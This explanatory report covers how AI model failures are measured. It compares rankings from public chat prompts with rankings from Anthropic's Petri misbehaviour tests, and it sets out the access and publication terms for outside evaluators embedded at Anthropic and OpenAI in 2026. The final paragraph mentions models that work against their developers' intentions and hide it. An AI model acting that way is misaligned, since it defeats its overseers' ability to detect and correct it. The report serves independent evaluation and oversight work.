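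Published failure rates account for the number of attempts but often come from someone else's tasks, so they may be more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often one will fail. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge how 15 models from four companies responded to 10,000 public chat prompts. They compared the resulting ranking for 11 of the models with one from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing models in invented conversations. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

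The agreement is surprising because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour and most of the public prompts were ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mainly detect common faults, such as made-up facts, in which case the rankings would be less informative about rare and dangerous ones. When they compared OpenAI's own models on one type of failure at a time, the rankings from public chats matched those from real use less closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.57 (1 would be a perfect match). A team worried about a particular failure should look for results on that failure rather than rely on an overall ranking.

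### Evaluators inside the companies

Suppliers hold far more evidence than any group of customers could pool, but they keep most of it private. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators see some of it.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. This gives them more access and independence than Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the August report alone, and Anthropic could have blocked publication of their review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing.

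Anthropic can still redact confidential information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

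OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal tests, which it says is not "employee-like" access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions from the rest. An unredacted version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

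According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

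In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that this falls well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. This is a serious limit because employees often know about problems that outsiders wouldn't think to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

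These assessments can help customers most with failures they are unlikely to find on their own, such as a model that works against its developer's intentions and hides it. They are less useful for ordinary failures, because OpenAI's first round focuses on models during training and internal use. They are also slow compared with model releases. Transluce's six weeks start in early December 2026 and will end in mid-January at the earliest, by which time some of its findings may describe a model that customers have already replaced.
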